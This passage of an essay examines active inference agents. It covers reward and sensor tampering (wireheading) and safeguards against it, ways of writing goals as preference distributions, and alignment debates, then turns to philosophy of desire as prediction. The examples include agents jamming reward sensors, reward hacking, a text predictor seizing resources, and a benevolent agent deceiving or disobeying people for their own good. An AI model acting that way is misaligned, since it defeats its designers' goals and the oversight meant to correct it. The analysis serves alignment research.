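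An agent with preferences over states of the world can still have an incentive to tamper with its reward sensor if it uses the reward as evidence of which states are valuable. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess program assigns twice as much probability to losing being bad (worth −1) as to losing being good (worth 1), and a neutral position is worth 0 in both cases. The program can lose deliberately and set its reward sensor to 1. Its learning rule treats this reward as proof that losing is good, so the plan has a value of 1, which is higher than the value of the neutral position.

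Everitt and Hutter's safeguard compares two predictions of the reward the agent will observe, one from its model of the world, including its sensors, and one from its beliefs about what is valuable. The agent may take only actions for which the two predictions agree in every state that might result. This rules out the chess program's trick, because the world model predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, while the beliefs about value give that reward a probability of only one third. In a simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions, a reward-seeker always chose a state in which its sensor falsely reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, an agent with the safeguard could choose only states in which its sensor reported the reward correctly. The designer doesn't have to list every way to tamper with the sensors, but must identify some states in which they certainly work.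 The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter call it a tentative start.

### Two ways to tamper with a reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between tampering with a reward function's input and tampering with the function itself. Jamming the temperature sensor is an example of the first, and rewriting table C so that the agent prefers a cold room is an example of the second. Researchers call either one "wireheading", after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains and neglected to eat.

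Preferences over states address only the first kind. The usual answer to the second is for the agent to judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now. An agent that currently prefers a warm room would judge a successor that prefers cold to be a poor one, since it would let the room cool. Hibbard proves that an agent that judges this way, and changes itself only for a strict improvement, will never change its utility function, assuming that its environment can't read or alter its program. The heater agent has to use its current goals because if it scored each future with whatever C it would have by then, rewriting C to fit a cold room would look like an easy success.

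Everitt and colleagues use diagrams in which arrows show what affects what to find out what an agent has reason to influence. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that thing to its reward. When C covers readings, such a chain runs from the decision through the sensor and the reading to the score. When C covers the room, the chain runs through the room, and the sensor affects the score only by informing the agent's later decisions. In that case, they argue, the agent's only possible reason to influence the sensor is to make it more informative.

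This is what a designer would want, but it doesn't carry over directly to expected free energy. The ambiguity term depends directly on how the sensor behaves, which adds an arrow from the sensor to the score. That dependence is why the agent that heated the room also jammed the sensor. The diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one exists, so the numbers were needed to confirm this one.

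Another approach is to leave the incentive in place and prevent the agent from acting on it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a design problem that calls for systems that do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. For the heater, that might mean putting the sensor in a locked box. The lock works whatever C ranges over, but only if the agent can't open it, whereas preferences over the room would work even if it could.

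### Goals set in latent states

Some active inference researchers have moved goals into hidden states, which they also call latent states, for reasons of their own. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, reserve the word "intentional" for agents that pursue an intended hidden state. They call the standard planner, with its preferences over outcomes, merely "sentient", by which they mean that it plans with the sensory consequences of its actions in view. (They define both words technically and make no claim about conscious experience.)

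An intentional agent works backwards from its intended state. It finds the states from which it could reach the goal in one step, then in two, and so on until it reaches its present state. It then penalizes any action that leads to a state from which it can make no progress. It chooses plans with probability proportional to exp(−G − penalty), where G is the usual expected free energy. In a maze, the penalty marks dead ends, so the agent can head for a distant exit while looking only a few steps ahead. Friston and colleagues also apply the method to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and to the video game Pong, where it restores the performance of a simulated player that otherwise fails once the game becomes harder.

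Suppose the heater needs fuel, and the agent has an hour to fetch it and light the burner. If tampering with the sensor would use up the hour, the penalty counts against tampering, because the agent could no longer warm the room in time. But the penalty doesn't apply to jamming the sensor once the room is warm, because that blocks no progress. G still contains the preferences over outcomes, so the agent has two goals that may conflict, and its behaviour depends on which has more weight.

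Friston and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to plan efficiently. A LessWrong commentary on their paper points out that speed is a capability, not a safety property. The commentary also favours planning in terms of states on safety grounds, but says that no paper has yet made a complete case for it. Friston and colleagues accept that the method suits only agents with precisely stated goals and good knowledge of how one state leads to another. They defend the first condition by arguing that one can't form an intention without saying fairly precisely what one intends. That may be true of lighting a burner, but people also have vague intentions, such as to be better parents.

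### What preferences over states still require

Preferences over the room protect against tampering only if the agent's model can represent tampering. Suppose the model has no state for "sensor stuck" and assumes that every reading is accurate. The agent discovers a button that jams the sensor, presses it a few times and gets a warm reading each time. It concludes that the button always warms the room. With a 0.99 preference for a warm room, the button has a risk of 0.01 and the heater a risk of 0.43, the same figures as for an agent that cares only about the reading. The agent therefore presses the button, wrongly believing that it warms the room.

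A model that includes a stuck sensor may still be wrong about when the sensor sticks. Suppose the agent is unsure whether the button jams the sensor, in which case the room is warm with probability 0.1, or starts a second heater that always works. With the same 0.99 preference, the agent will press the button instead of running the first heater whenever it gives the second heater a probability above 0.78. Other evidence, such as frost on the window, could correct the mistake, but only if the model links frost to the room's temperature.

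The states must also mean what the designer intended. Hibbard's agent starts with a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and has to find something in its learned model that matches. It may find no match and either fail or keep searching, or it may find several. Everitt and Hutter add that designers who can't interpret the agent's representation of the world, as can happen with a neural network, may struggle to write a utility function over it. This difficulty led modellers to define preferences over observations instead.

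A learned state may also not match its label. An agent that has only ever known a room through one sensor might learn "warm room" as "warm air around the sensor". In ordinary use, the two are indistinguishable. But the agent could then satisfy its preference by holding a candle under the sensor. The room would stay cold, even though the sensor was working correctly and the agent had not tampered with anything.

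## Writing down an artificial agent's values as preferences

The designer of an artificial agent has to fill in C or supply a rule that does so. After deciding what C ranges over and how sharp it should be, the designer has to give every outcome a number, and may use a different C for each time step. Small experiments show that these choices can have effects that are hard to predict from C alone.

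### Soft goals, hard goals and intermediate steps

Torresan and colleagues compared four ways of writing down the same goal. An agent starts in the top left corner of a 3×3 grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. It always knows which square it is on, but it has to learn where its four possible moves lead. Each episode allows four moves, so there are 256 possible plans. Six succeed, each combining two moves down with two moves right.

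A hard goal puts nearly all the preferred probability on one square, while a soft goal also gives some to the squares nearby. Half the agents had the final corner as their target throughout. The others had a separate C for each step, giving them intermediate goals that together marked out one route. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

| | How the agents performed |
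|---|---|
| Hard goals, intermediate steps | All ten succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft goals, intermediate steps | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft goals, no intermediate steps | Improved, dipped sharply near episode 50, then recovered; 15 per cent of time at the goal |
| Hard goals, no intermediate steps | Much the same, with a smaller dip; 14.2 per cent of time at the goal |

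(An agent can be at the goal only on the last of the five time steps, so 20 per cent would be a perfect record.)

The agents with hard goals and intermediate steps did best, but the designer had in effect solved the maze for them. They kept to one route and learned less about where other moves led. The agents without intermediate steps eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that these agents might cope better if something blocked a path.

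Soft goals worked less well with intermediate steps because each move in this grid has only one possible result. An agent that knows the grid expects to be on exactly one square at each step, so no plan can match a preference spread over several squares. The correct route's risk was therefore not clearly lower than that of the others.

The dip near episode 50 has a less obvious cause, which is that not knowing where a plan leads can make it look better than a plan that works. Suppose C gives 0.92 to the final corner and 0.01 to each other square, at every step. A successful plan that the agent knows well passes through three other squares first, and its risk over the four moves adds up to 13.9. If the agent has hardly tried a plan, it may predict that all nine squares are equally likely after each move. The total risk of that plan is only 7.6, because spread-out predictions lower the KL divergence.

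Two other parts of the design limited the damage. The agents also considered how well each plan fitted their observations, which counted against unfamiliar plans, and they chose each move by adding up the support for it across all plans. They still sometimes chose the wrong moves, and Torresan and colleagues attribute the drops in performance to this. The agents did learn from these mistakes where the unfamiliar plans led.

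Torresan and colleagues recommend softer goals to limit this error, but softening doesn't help in my example. If the preferred probability falls by a factor of e for each square away from the corner, the known route scores 9.3 and the unfamiliar plan 2.5. Intermediate goals do help. When the original hard preferences are moved along the route one square at a time, the known route scores 0.3 and the unfamiliar plan still scores 7.6.

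### Changing a preference or changing a signal

An agent may neglect something important because C gives it too little weight or because the agent has poor information about it, and a designer may mistake the second fault for the first. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) compared remedies for these two faults in a simulated animal with three bodily needs.

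The animal lives on a 6×6 grid with one food square and one water square. Its food and water reserves fall by one level per step. Drinking puts it under water, where it loses two levels of oxygen per step. It regains one level per step on land. It dies if any reserve falls too low. It can't observe its reserves directly and relies on signals that are each correct 65 per cent of the time.

One remedy raised the precision of the signal for whichever need seemed most urgent, making it correct 90 per cent of the time, and lowered the other two to 52.5 per cent. The other remedy left the signals alone and rewrote C at each step, so that a thirstier animal had a stronger preference for water and a hungrier one for food. Grimbly and colleagues tested both on 11 layouts of the grid, in episodes of 120 steps:

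| | Average share of the episode survived |
|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 0.56 |
| More precise signal | 0.83 |
| Reweighted preferences | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.94 |

The gain from reweighting alone was uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.27. After seeing the results, Grimbly and colleagues divided the layouts into two groups. Reweighting had raised survival by 0.36 on the five layouts where the unmodified animal struggled, and lowered survival by 0.11 on the six where the unmodified animal coped. This suggested that reweighting commits an animal too strongly to one need, which helps only if the animal is already failing.

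They then tested this idea on 72 new layouts, and the results did not support it. Reweighting made almost no difference on the hardest third (−0.008) and helped most on the easiest third (+0.190). Across all 72 layouts, each remedy improved survival on average, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The hardest layouts may have been too hard for the remedies to help. On 51 of the 72, the unmodified animal typically survived about ten steps, roughly as long as full reserves would last without food or water.

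Reweighting also changed what the animals learned, even though C plays no direct part in the learning rule. Animals with reweighted preferences stayed further from the lethal limits and so experienced a narrower range of bodily conditions. They learned slightly more about the conditions they met, but less about the full range. The grid-world agents with intermediate goals had a similar gap in their knowledge. In both cases, changing only the goals also changed the agent's later beliefs about the world, because the goals determined what it experienced.

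The comparison doesn't show that better signals are generally more useful than better preferences, because the precision remedy could improve the oxygen signal, while the preference remedy adjusted only food and water. But a designer couldn't tell from survival figures alone which remedy an animal was using.

### What the numbers commit the designer to

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* recommends active inference for its caution and expects the risk term to steer agents away from outcomes that C makes very improbable. How strongly agents avoid these outcomes depends on numbers that are easy to misjudge.

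Suppose an assistant can book a flight for a customer or leave the booking undone. The designer gives a correct booking a preferred probability of 0.90, no booking 0.09 and a wrong booking 0.01. If the assistant will find out afterwards whether it was right, it will book whenever it is more than about 35 per cent sure, even though these preferences look cautious, with a wrong booking nine times less probable than none. If it counted only the average log preference, it would need to be 49 per cent sure. The threshold is lower because the assistant also counts information gain, which in effect rewards it for discovering whether its guess was right.

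To make the assistant wait until it is 95 per cent sure, the designer would have to lower the preferred probability of a wrong booking to about 10⁻²¹. Ordinary rewards of 1 for a correct booking, 0 for no booking and −19 for a wrong one would set the same threshold. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 10⁻³ and 10⁻²¹, so a designer would do better to choose rewards first and convert them to preferred probabilities.

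Both formats require the designer to say how much better one outcome is than another. A preference distribution also fixes how much the agent will give up for information, because goals and curiosity share one scale. This can be useful, since the designer might otherwise overlook that decision. But the designer can't easily check that the decision is right, because Wei's condition for keeping an agent on its task compares reward with information under the best possible policy, which the designer usually doesn't know.

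Equal preferences can also cause trouble. Suppose a household robot can carry a tray along two routes, one of which is safe while the other breaks a vase half the time. The designer has no view about the vase, and so gives "intact" and "broken" a probability of one half each. The dangerous route matches this preference perfectly, while the safe one has an extra risk of 0.69, so the robot has a reason to put the vase in danger. To make the robot indifferent, the designer has to leave the vase out of the risk calculation. *Possible Principles* proposes equal preferences for everything except human harm, and predicts that they will leave the agent's behaviour largely unchanged. That holds only if the preferences about harm are strong enough to outweigh the incentive to vary other outcomes.

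### Whether people can read the result

Many supporters of this approach care more about transparency than about the numbers. An active inference planner keeps its goals in C and its beliefs about the world in other tables, so an inspector could in principle find out whether a bad action came from a bad goal or a false belief. *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (2023) even argues that committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem" at one level. *Active Inference: A method for Phenotyping Agency in AI systems?* (2026) argues that active inference agents, unlike neural networks that turn inputs directly into actions, expose their uncertainty and the alternatives they compared.

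This is plausible for the flight assistant, whose C has three entries, but much less so for a system with millions of learned states. Wen (2025) supports building AI this way in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, but concedes that numerical preferences in a complex environment are no more transparent than a neural network's weights.

Wen proposes writing the tables in ordinary language and having a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, reason with them. Preferences would pass from people to a top-level agent and then to more specialised ones, along with safety rules that the agents can't change. An example entry for C is "Maintain solution parsimony with 95% confidence while satisfying all test cases."

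People can read that sentence, but it doesn't specify how much simplicity is worth giving up to pass one more test. The numerical version of C had to specify this. In the verbal version, the language model weighs the two each time it compares plans, with no written record of the tradeoff. Wen acknowledges that reasoning in language may be hard to debug and may be less transparent than it looks. The proposal is untested, and Wen suggests trying it on a set of abstract puzzles while also measuring how well agents respond to correction and whether their preferences drift.

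### Whose preferences count

Someone has to decide whose values an agent's preference distribution, C, should encode. *Possible Principles* proposes that an agent should learn other people's models of the world and act to fulfil the preferences in them. It defines a person's well-being as the log probability of their experiences under their own model, and harm as the negative of that value. A robot's C would then give high probability to low levels of human harm. The paper offers this as a sketch of Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being.

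This definition treats a person's expectations as their preferences, which gives strange results when the two differ. A commuter who is sure the train will be late suffers "harm" when it arrives on time, and a gift with a probability of one in a thousand counts as 6.9 units of harm. To avoid this, the robot would have to calculate harm from what people prefer rather than what they predict, which requires keeping beliefs and desires separate.

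The definition also allows a robot to reduce harm by changing the person. If the person learns to expect little, getting little will seldom surprise them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises this problem for any system that aims to satisfy expressed preferences. It argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction, so a system could gain approval by shaping what they want. A measure of satisfied preferences would not distinguish this from real help. Recording people's preferences once and keeping them fixed is not enough either, because a snapshot may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

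When several people are affected, the designer also has to decide how to weigh their interests. *Possible Principles* suggests treating everyone equally and independently, by multiplying identical preference distributions. The shape of that distribution determines whether the robot's preferences depend on how harm is divided or only on the total, which is a moral question. If preferred probability falls exponentially with harm, which is one of the paper's examples, only the total matters. Ten units of harm to one person are then as bad as five units to each of two people. If log probability instead falls with the square of harm, the robot will prefer the even split. The paper acknowledges that choosing the joint distribution is "a complex ethical and societal question" beyond its scope.

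*Possible Principles* also concedes that an agent that understands people well could use that understanding to manipulate them. Even a benevolent agent might deceive people for their own good, or disobey orders that it thinks would leave them worse off. The paper therefore suggests limiting what such agents can do until they understand well enough what benefits people. That is sensible, but the limits would have to come from outside the agent's preferences.

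Agents share goals only if they have compatible prior preferences (C). Two chess players can agree completely about the rules, the position and the likely consequences of each move, and still want opposite results. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* holds that shared goals emerge from shared narratives, which shared generative models provide, but agents can share the rest of a model without having compatible preferences.

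### Whether a wrong goal does less harm in this form

The philosopher William Ratoff makes the most optimistic case in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?* (2021). He argues that future general AI will probably work by minimising prediction error, because people will choose that design, find it the easiest, or have no alternative. He thinks such an AI would come to share people's moral motivations, whatever its original ones were, and so would pose little threat.

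Beren Millidge, whose doctoral research compared active inference with reinforcement learning (*A Retrospective on Active Inference*, 2024), replied in *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022). The reply grants that an AI that only tried to match records of human behaviour would probably be safe. If the records contained no successful attempts to take over the world, its model would give such an attempt a very low probability. But the AI would act like an average person, which doesn't require superintelligence. To get more from it, its builders would specify a desired state of the world, and the same machinery would then reduce the difference between the actual state and the desired one, whatever that was.

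Millidge concludes that priors and utilities are equivalent ways to write down a goal, so switching from utilities to priors does not make alignment easier. He cites the complete class theorem, but the exponential formula is enough to support the equivalence. That formula carries any mistake in a reward function over into C, including a reward that gives the agent a reason to tamper with its sensors. Torresan and colleagues agree that specifying preferences "effectively corresponds" to designing a reward function. Information gain can change how an agent pursues a badly chosen goal, and sometimes improves its behavior, but the agent doesn't learn from it that the goal is wrong.

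Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, doubts for a different reason that writing values as preferences will help, despite working at VERSES, a company that develops active inference systems. Kiefer imagines a powerful text predictor that takes control of resources so that it receives only easily predictable inputs, and adds in a footnote, "In polite circles, this is called 'active inference'." Kiefer thinks the deeper problem is that digital agents have no motivation of their own. A living body's physical fluctuations help to produce its actions, whereas a digital computer suppresses such fluctuations to run its program. Kiefer argues that without real motivation, even an agent whose program minimises free energy can be expected to reward hack, which means scoring well in ways its designer did not intend.

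If Kiefer is right, no choice of C could make a digital agent care about anything. But a lack of real motivation can't fully explain reward hacking, because the lever-pressing rats that gave wireheading its name were alive and had real motivation.

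## Using one state for both jobs: desires as predictions that resist revision

The 2009 mountain car had no table C. It had only predictions, held with such high precision, or confidence, that when evidence contradicted them, the car moved to make them true instead of revising them. Some researchers think people work this way too, which would mean that desire is not a separate kind of state.

Junker and colleagues point out that these priors are optimistic in two ways. An animal expects its body to be in good condition, and it expects surroundings that will let it stay that way. In a barren valley it must keep expecting food, because it would stop looking if it accepted that there was none.

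### How a prediction moves an arm

The proposal is most convincing for simple movements. On the traditional view, the brain sends commands to the muscles. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2013), in *Predictions not commands*, argue that it sends predictions of proprioceptive signals, which tell the brain where the limbs are. When someone reaches for a mug, the steps are:

1. The motor cortex predicts the sensations of an arm that is already extending.
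2. Sensors in the muscles report that the arm is at rest.
3. The spinal cord compares the two, and the mismatch excites the nerve cells that contract the muscles.
4. The arm moves until the sensations match the prediction.

A reflex works roughly like a thermostat. *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025) treats reflexes as feedback loops whose set points are the brain's predictions. These predictions cover the whole path of the movement but leave the exact muscle forces to the reflexes. For this reason, Shipp, Adams and Friston (2013), in *Reflections on agranular architecture*, think "intentions" is a better name for these signals than "commands".

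William James proposed in 1890 that the idea of a movement's sensations produces the movement. But people can imagine raising an arm without raising it. In *Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations*, Wiese (2017) argues that precision, the weight the brain gives a signal, explains why. When predicted and actual sensations differ, the brain can either revise the prediction or move the arm. If it gives too much weight to sensory signals that the arm is at rest, it drops the prediction and the arm stays still. To move the arm, it must give those signals less weight. To imagine or watch a movement without copying it, the brain must also weaken the signals that drive the reflexes.

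Experiments support the claim that people feel less while they move. When people try to reproduce a force on their finger by pressing with another finger, they press too hard. They do better when they use a joystick to make a robot press. People with schizophrenia are more accurate than others when they press directly. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* (Brown, Adams and colleagues, 2013) describes simulations of an agent that doesn't turn down its senses. The agent can still move if it becomes more confident in its prediction, but it then wrongly infers that an outside force is pushing back. Brown and colleagues compare this error to a delusion.

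According to a rival theory, the brain uses a copy of each motor command to predict the resulting touch, and well-predicted touches feel weaker. Brown, Adams and colleagues object that touches applied by an experimenter also feel weaker during movement, even though the person can't predict them. The evidence from tickling is less clear. In a 1999 experiment, people found their own touch more ticklish when a robot delayed or redirected it, as the rival theory predicts. A 2015 experiment found no such effect when people were unaware of the disturbance. Wiese attributes the difference to attention, but concedes that this may need further testing.

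The findings are good evidence that the brain weakens sensory signals during movement, but weaker evidence that it sends no motor commands, because a brain that sent commands could also weaken those signals.

### From movements to desires

In *Beyond desire?* (2020), the philosopher Andy Clark extends the account to desires in general. He describes them as webs of prior beliefs that shape an agent's predictions, and holds that one construct plays the role of both belief and desire. Junker and colleagues quote his suggestion that desires are "varying forms and time-scales of prediction". Someone who wants coffee predicts that they will drink it in a few minutes. That prediction leads to others about walking to the kitchen and lifting a mug, and eventually to predictions of bodily sensations, which reflexes fulfil. How strongly a desire motivates someone depends on its precision relative to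 that of competing predictions.

Treating desires as predictions has an advantage over many philosophical accounts of desire, which hold that desires cause actions but don't explain how a desire moves the muscles. A reaching movement takes about a second, so a false prediction about the arm soon becomes true. But hunger or cold can last for days, and an animal that mispredicts its own condition for that long may be in trouble.

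### What a cold animal perceives

Suppose an animal predicts that its temperature is 37°C, but its nerves report 35°C. If both have bell-shaped uncertainty, Bayes' rule gives an average weighted by precision:

estimate = (prediction precision × 37 + signal precision × 35) / (prediction precision + signal precision)

With a prediction precision of 4 and a signal precision of 1, the estimate is (148 + 35)/5, or 36.6°C. The table keeps the signal precision at 1 and varies the other:

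| Precision of the prediction | Estimated temperature | Shortfall the animal perceives | Push to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35.4°C | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 36.0°C | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 36.6°C | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 36.98°C | 0.02 | 1.98 |

The push to act equals the gap between the estimate and the signal, multiplied by the signal's precision. An error of this kind drives action in the equations of Brown, Adams and colleagues. So the firmer the goal, the harder the animal shivers and the less it perceives its own need. If the goal has a precision of 100, an animal that is two degrees too cold concludes that its temperature is almost exactly right.

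Shivering still works, because the reflex responds to the error and not to the estimate. If the animal warms up to 36°C, the push halves to 0.99, as it should. But the estimate can mislead any decision that depends on it. An animal that is eating and believes it is at 36.98°C has no reason to leave its food and find shelter. The error could guide that decision too, but it would then be serving as a belief about how cold the animal is.

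Yon and colleagues call precision "zero-sum", since giving a prediction more weight means giving the evidence less. The estimate depends only on the ratio between the two, so a prediction precision of 1 and a signal precision of 0.01 also give 36.98°C, but the push to act falls to about 0.02. Reducing the signal's precision everywhere would therefore prevent the action it was meant to permit. The theory needs a low weight for errors that travel up to revise the brain's estimates and a separate, high weight for errors that drive reflexes, a distinction Wiese draws.

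### What the agent gets wrong

Junker and colleagues cite Wiese for the claim that such agents must misrepresent their surroundings. Wiese argues only that the brain misrepresents the reliability of its senses, because it treats a clear signal from a resting arm as if it were noisy. He leaves open whether the prediction that the arm is moving is also a misrepresentation. If the prediction works like a desire, it isn't false just because it is unfulfilled. But if it also serves as the agent's picture of the world, as it does for the cold animal, then the agent must misrepresent its surroundings, as Junker and colleagues claim.

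Wiese considers the misrepresentation useful in itself. He contrasts it with a convex rear-view mirror, which makes cars look further away as a side effect of showing more of the road. A mirror without the side effect would be better, but a brain that judged its senses accurately before moving could not move, or would have to risk the delusion about outside forces. Clark objected that if the brain sets precision optimally, it seems odd to call it a misrepresentation. Wiese replies that a setting can be the best one for acting and still be wrong about how noisy the senses are. I find this convincing, but it means that precision depends on what the agent is about to do as well as on how reliable something is.

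Klein's *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) reports a blunter objection from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. Many supporters of the theory say that what we perceive is the brain's best current hypothesis about the world. On that view, if the hypothesis that guides action is that we have already reached the goal, we act because we hallucinate success, a conclusion Klein calls absurd.

One reply is that the brain can discount sensory signals selectively. Junker and colleagues mention the philosopher Miller Tate, who explains motivation by predictions that are effectively impossible to revise. An agent with such a prediction need not ignore all other evidence. Someone reaching for a mug can hold firm predictions about how the arm will feel and weak ones about where the mug is. If another person nudges the mug, the brain uses vision to correct the mug's expected position and adjusts the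 path of the arm, while the prediction of holding the mug stays fixed. This reply works less well for the cold animal, because the signal it has to discount is the one it uses to detect its need.

Another reply puts the goal at a higher level of the model. Suppose the upper level predicts a usual temperature of 37°C with a precision of 100, and the lower level allows the current temperature to differ from the usual one, typically by two degrees (a precision of 0.25). Given a reading of 35°C, the animal estimates its current temperature at 35.4°C and its usual one at 37.0°C. Its goal is firm and its perception fairly accurate, but the push to act is only 0.4 because the link between the levels is loose. Tightening the link strengthens the push but also draws the estimate back towards 37°C. To have both a strong push and an accurate estimate, the animal needs some further process that compares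 the two levels and acts on the difference.

The goal could also be a prediction about the future, such as being warm in an hour, which doesn't contradict a reading of 35°C now. *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) describes planning as a process in which the agent assumes that it will get what it wants and infers which behaviour would bring that about. Suppose the animal starts out equally likely to choose shelter or the open, and that shelter guarantees warmth while the open gives a 25 per cent chance of it. If the animal assumes that it will be warm, it infers a probability of 0.8 that it will go into the shelter.

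If it chooses with those probabilities, it will be warm 85 per cent of the time, although it has assumed 100 per cent. It needs the 85 per cent figure to decide whether to gather dry leaves in case the night goes badly. It therefore has to keep a realistic forecast alongside the optimistic one, and having two distributions over the same outcome removes much of the simplicity of the single-state view.

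### Whether predictions can motivate

Klein's main argument (2018) is that predictions alone don't explain why an animal does one thing and not another. An agent with desires can combine the value of each outcome with its probability and compare the results, whereas an agent with only predictions seems to need a forecast of its own behaviour for every situation. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,024 situations. Klein concludes that the available proposals either fail to match the evidence or require too much computation.

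The intractability charge is strongest against an agent that stores each forecast separately. A generative model can calculate forecasts when it needs them, just as a person can multiply large numbers without memorising the answers. It still needs a way to determine which predictions take priority when they conflict. Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, adds that correcting errors may be too slow when a lion is approaching. If an error signal indicates only that a guess was wrong, the brain needs many guesses to identify what is there. If the signal describes the whole difference between the guess and the truth, it may carry as much information as the original signal. Klein accepts that the trade-off is worthwhile in some systems, including parts of vision and motor control.

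A related complaint, from the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone, is that the theory explains why animals leave dark, empty rooms by asserting that they predict they will leave. Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that ordinary explanations are no better. Saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable is also close to circular. They then offer several sources for the high precision of goals:

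- Evolution fixes some predictions about the body.
- Repetition strengthens habits.
- People adopt expectations from parents and peers.
- Reducing error faster than expected encourages an agent to take up a goal.

Predictions have no fixed order of priority. In a hunger striker, a political expectation temporarily has higher precision than the expectation of a full stomach. Van de Cruys and colleagues also cite placebos, where a confident expectation of relief can reduce pain and even alter activity in the spinal cord. This shows that an expectation can help bring about what it predicts, but not that wanting relief consists in expecting it, since a patient may badly want relief and expect none.

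The hunger striker example also leaves open what sets the precision. If the person raises it because the cause matters to them, the theory is explaining one desire with another. Junker and colleagues warn that this would put a second agent inside the first. In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) propose a mechanism that needs no inner agent. They call the predictions that take priority "first priors" and argue that affect, or feeling, shifts precision as circumstances change. A thirsty person then experiences a glass of water as inviting. This account fits experience well and explains precision through something psychologists can study. But if feelings adjust precision according to how well things are going for the person, they are registering value, which prediction was supposed to do.

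### The contaminated water

Klein's later argument, in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), concerns how goals change. Junker and colleagues illustrate it with the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". The prediction must survive long periods of thirst without a drink if it is to make a thirsty agent search for water. But it should change at once when the agent learns that the water is contaminated.

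A prediction strong enough to keep the agent searching for water can also be too strong for a warning to overturn. Suppose the agent starts with odds of a million to one that it will drink, and each thirsty hour without water halves those odds. After 20 hours the odds are about even, so the agent needs at least that much initial confidence to keep searching for a day. If it instead reads a warning notice at the start that cuts the odds by a factor of 100, they are still 10,000 to one, and the agent drinks. If the prediction were weak enough for the notice to overturn it, seven hours without water would overturn it too.

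Adding an exception for contaminated water would not be enough, because the agent would also need exceptions for poisoned wells, stolen bottles and everything else that might make drinking a bad idea. An agent with separate desires can adapt more easily, by keeping its beliefs about thirst and no longer wanting the tap water. Klein builds on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that any values can go with any degrees of belief.

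Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that the generative model also contains expectations about when to act on an error and when to revise a prediction, and that agents can learn these. They give the example of a child who expects to be brilliant at maths, discovers that she isn't, and revises the expectation, which had worked as a goal and now works as a belief. The example shows that an agent can revise a goal on evidence that it is out of reach. But the contaminated water is easily within reach, and the agent has to learn that getting it would be bad.

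I think a better defence is to make the firm prediction more general. If the agent firmly predicts that it will stay healthy and only loosely predicts that tap water will help, the notice can change the second prediction without changing the first. This works whenever someone wants a thing as a means to something else. It doesn't explain how people come to want different things for their own sake, as when someone loses interest in a harmless hobby that they can still pursue.

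### Perceiving one thing and wanting another

Yon and colleagues argue that one state can't both register that a hand is hanging empty at someone's side and express the wish for it to hold a mug. The theory therefore requires that perception of the hand be suspended until the prediction comes true. Yet people correct reaching movements as they make them, for example when something unexpectedly disturbs their arm.

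The motor theory has a partial answer, because the brain predicts a path as well as an end point. If a hand moves at 50 centimetres a second and the prediction runs a twentieth of a second ahead, the predicted and actual positions differ by only 2.5 centimetres, so the brain can follow the movement closely. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but they object to removing the distinction at every level.

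They also point to addiction, in which people can expect a drug to give them no pleasure and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, people feel driven to perform actions that they believe will have no effect. A defender could describe the addict as having two predictions, a precise one of taking the drug and an accurate one of not enjoying it. These predictions are consistent, so the evidence doesn't refute every theory built from predictions. But the theory then has to explain why the first prediction moves the body while the second only describes what will happen.

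*Born to Act* treats desire as action that an agent defers. Its model entails that people subjectively desire disorders of mood and motivation, despite the suffering these cause. That is hard to defend, because many people who can't stop washing their hands would say that they want to stop.

### Ties between equal options

In an old philosophical example named after Jean Buridan, a hungry donkey stands midway between two identical bales of hay. Junker and colleagues ask how an agent with only predictions could choose if it predicts both options with equal precision. Some philosophers think that breaking a tie requires an intention, a separate state that the agent adopts arbitrarily and then sticks to.

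Suppose one bale is three metres to the donkey's left and the other is three metres to its right. If the donkey averages two equally precise predictions, one that it will be at the left bale and one that it will be at the right, it predicts that it will stay where it is, and it would starve there even though its prediction was correct. A distribution with two peaks, one at each bale, avoids this because any small disturbance can send the donkey towards one of them.

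Junker and colleagues consider two such replies. The first, modelled on Clark's treatment of attention, is that some background expectation always favours one side, and the second is that random noise in the brain upsets the balance. They think both amount to denying that real ties exist. That seems right about the first reply but too strong for the second. The donkey can value the bales equally even if its nerve cells are not perfectly balanced, just as a person can be indifferent between two dishes and toss a coin. Belief and desire don't break the tie by themselves either, since two options can be equally probable and equally valuable. Once noise has tipped the donkey to the left, a firm prediction of going left would keep it on course, which is part of what an intention is for.

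Weakness of will is harder to explain. Junker and colleagues note that, on some accounts, people can act against their strongest desire, as when someone gets up at six while wanting above all to stay in bed. If the most precise prediction always produces the action, people always act on their strongest desire, and anyone who gets up must have wanted to get up more. A defender could say otherwise only by measuring the precision of each prediction before the person moves.

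## Testing whether a preference distribution is a belief or a desire

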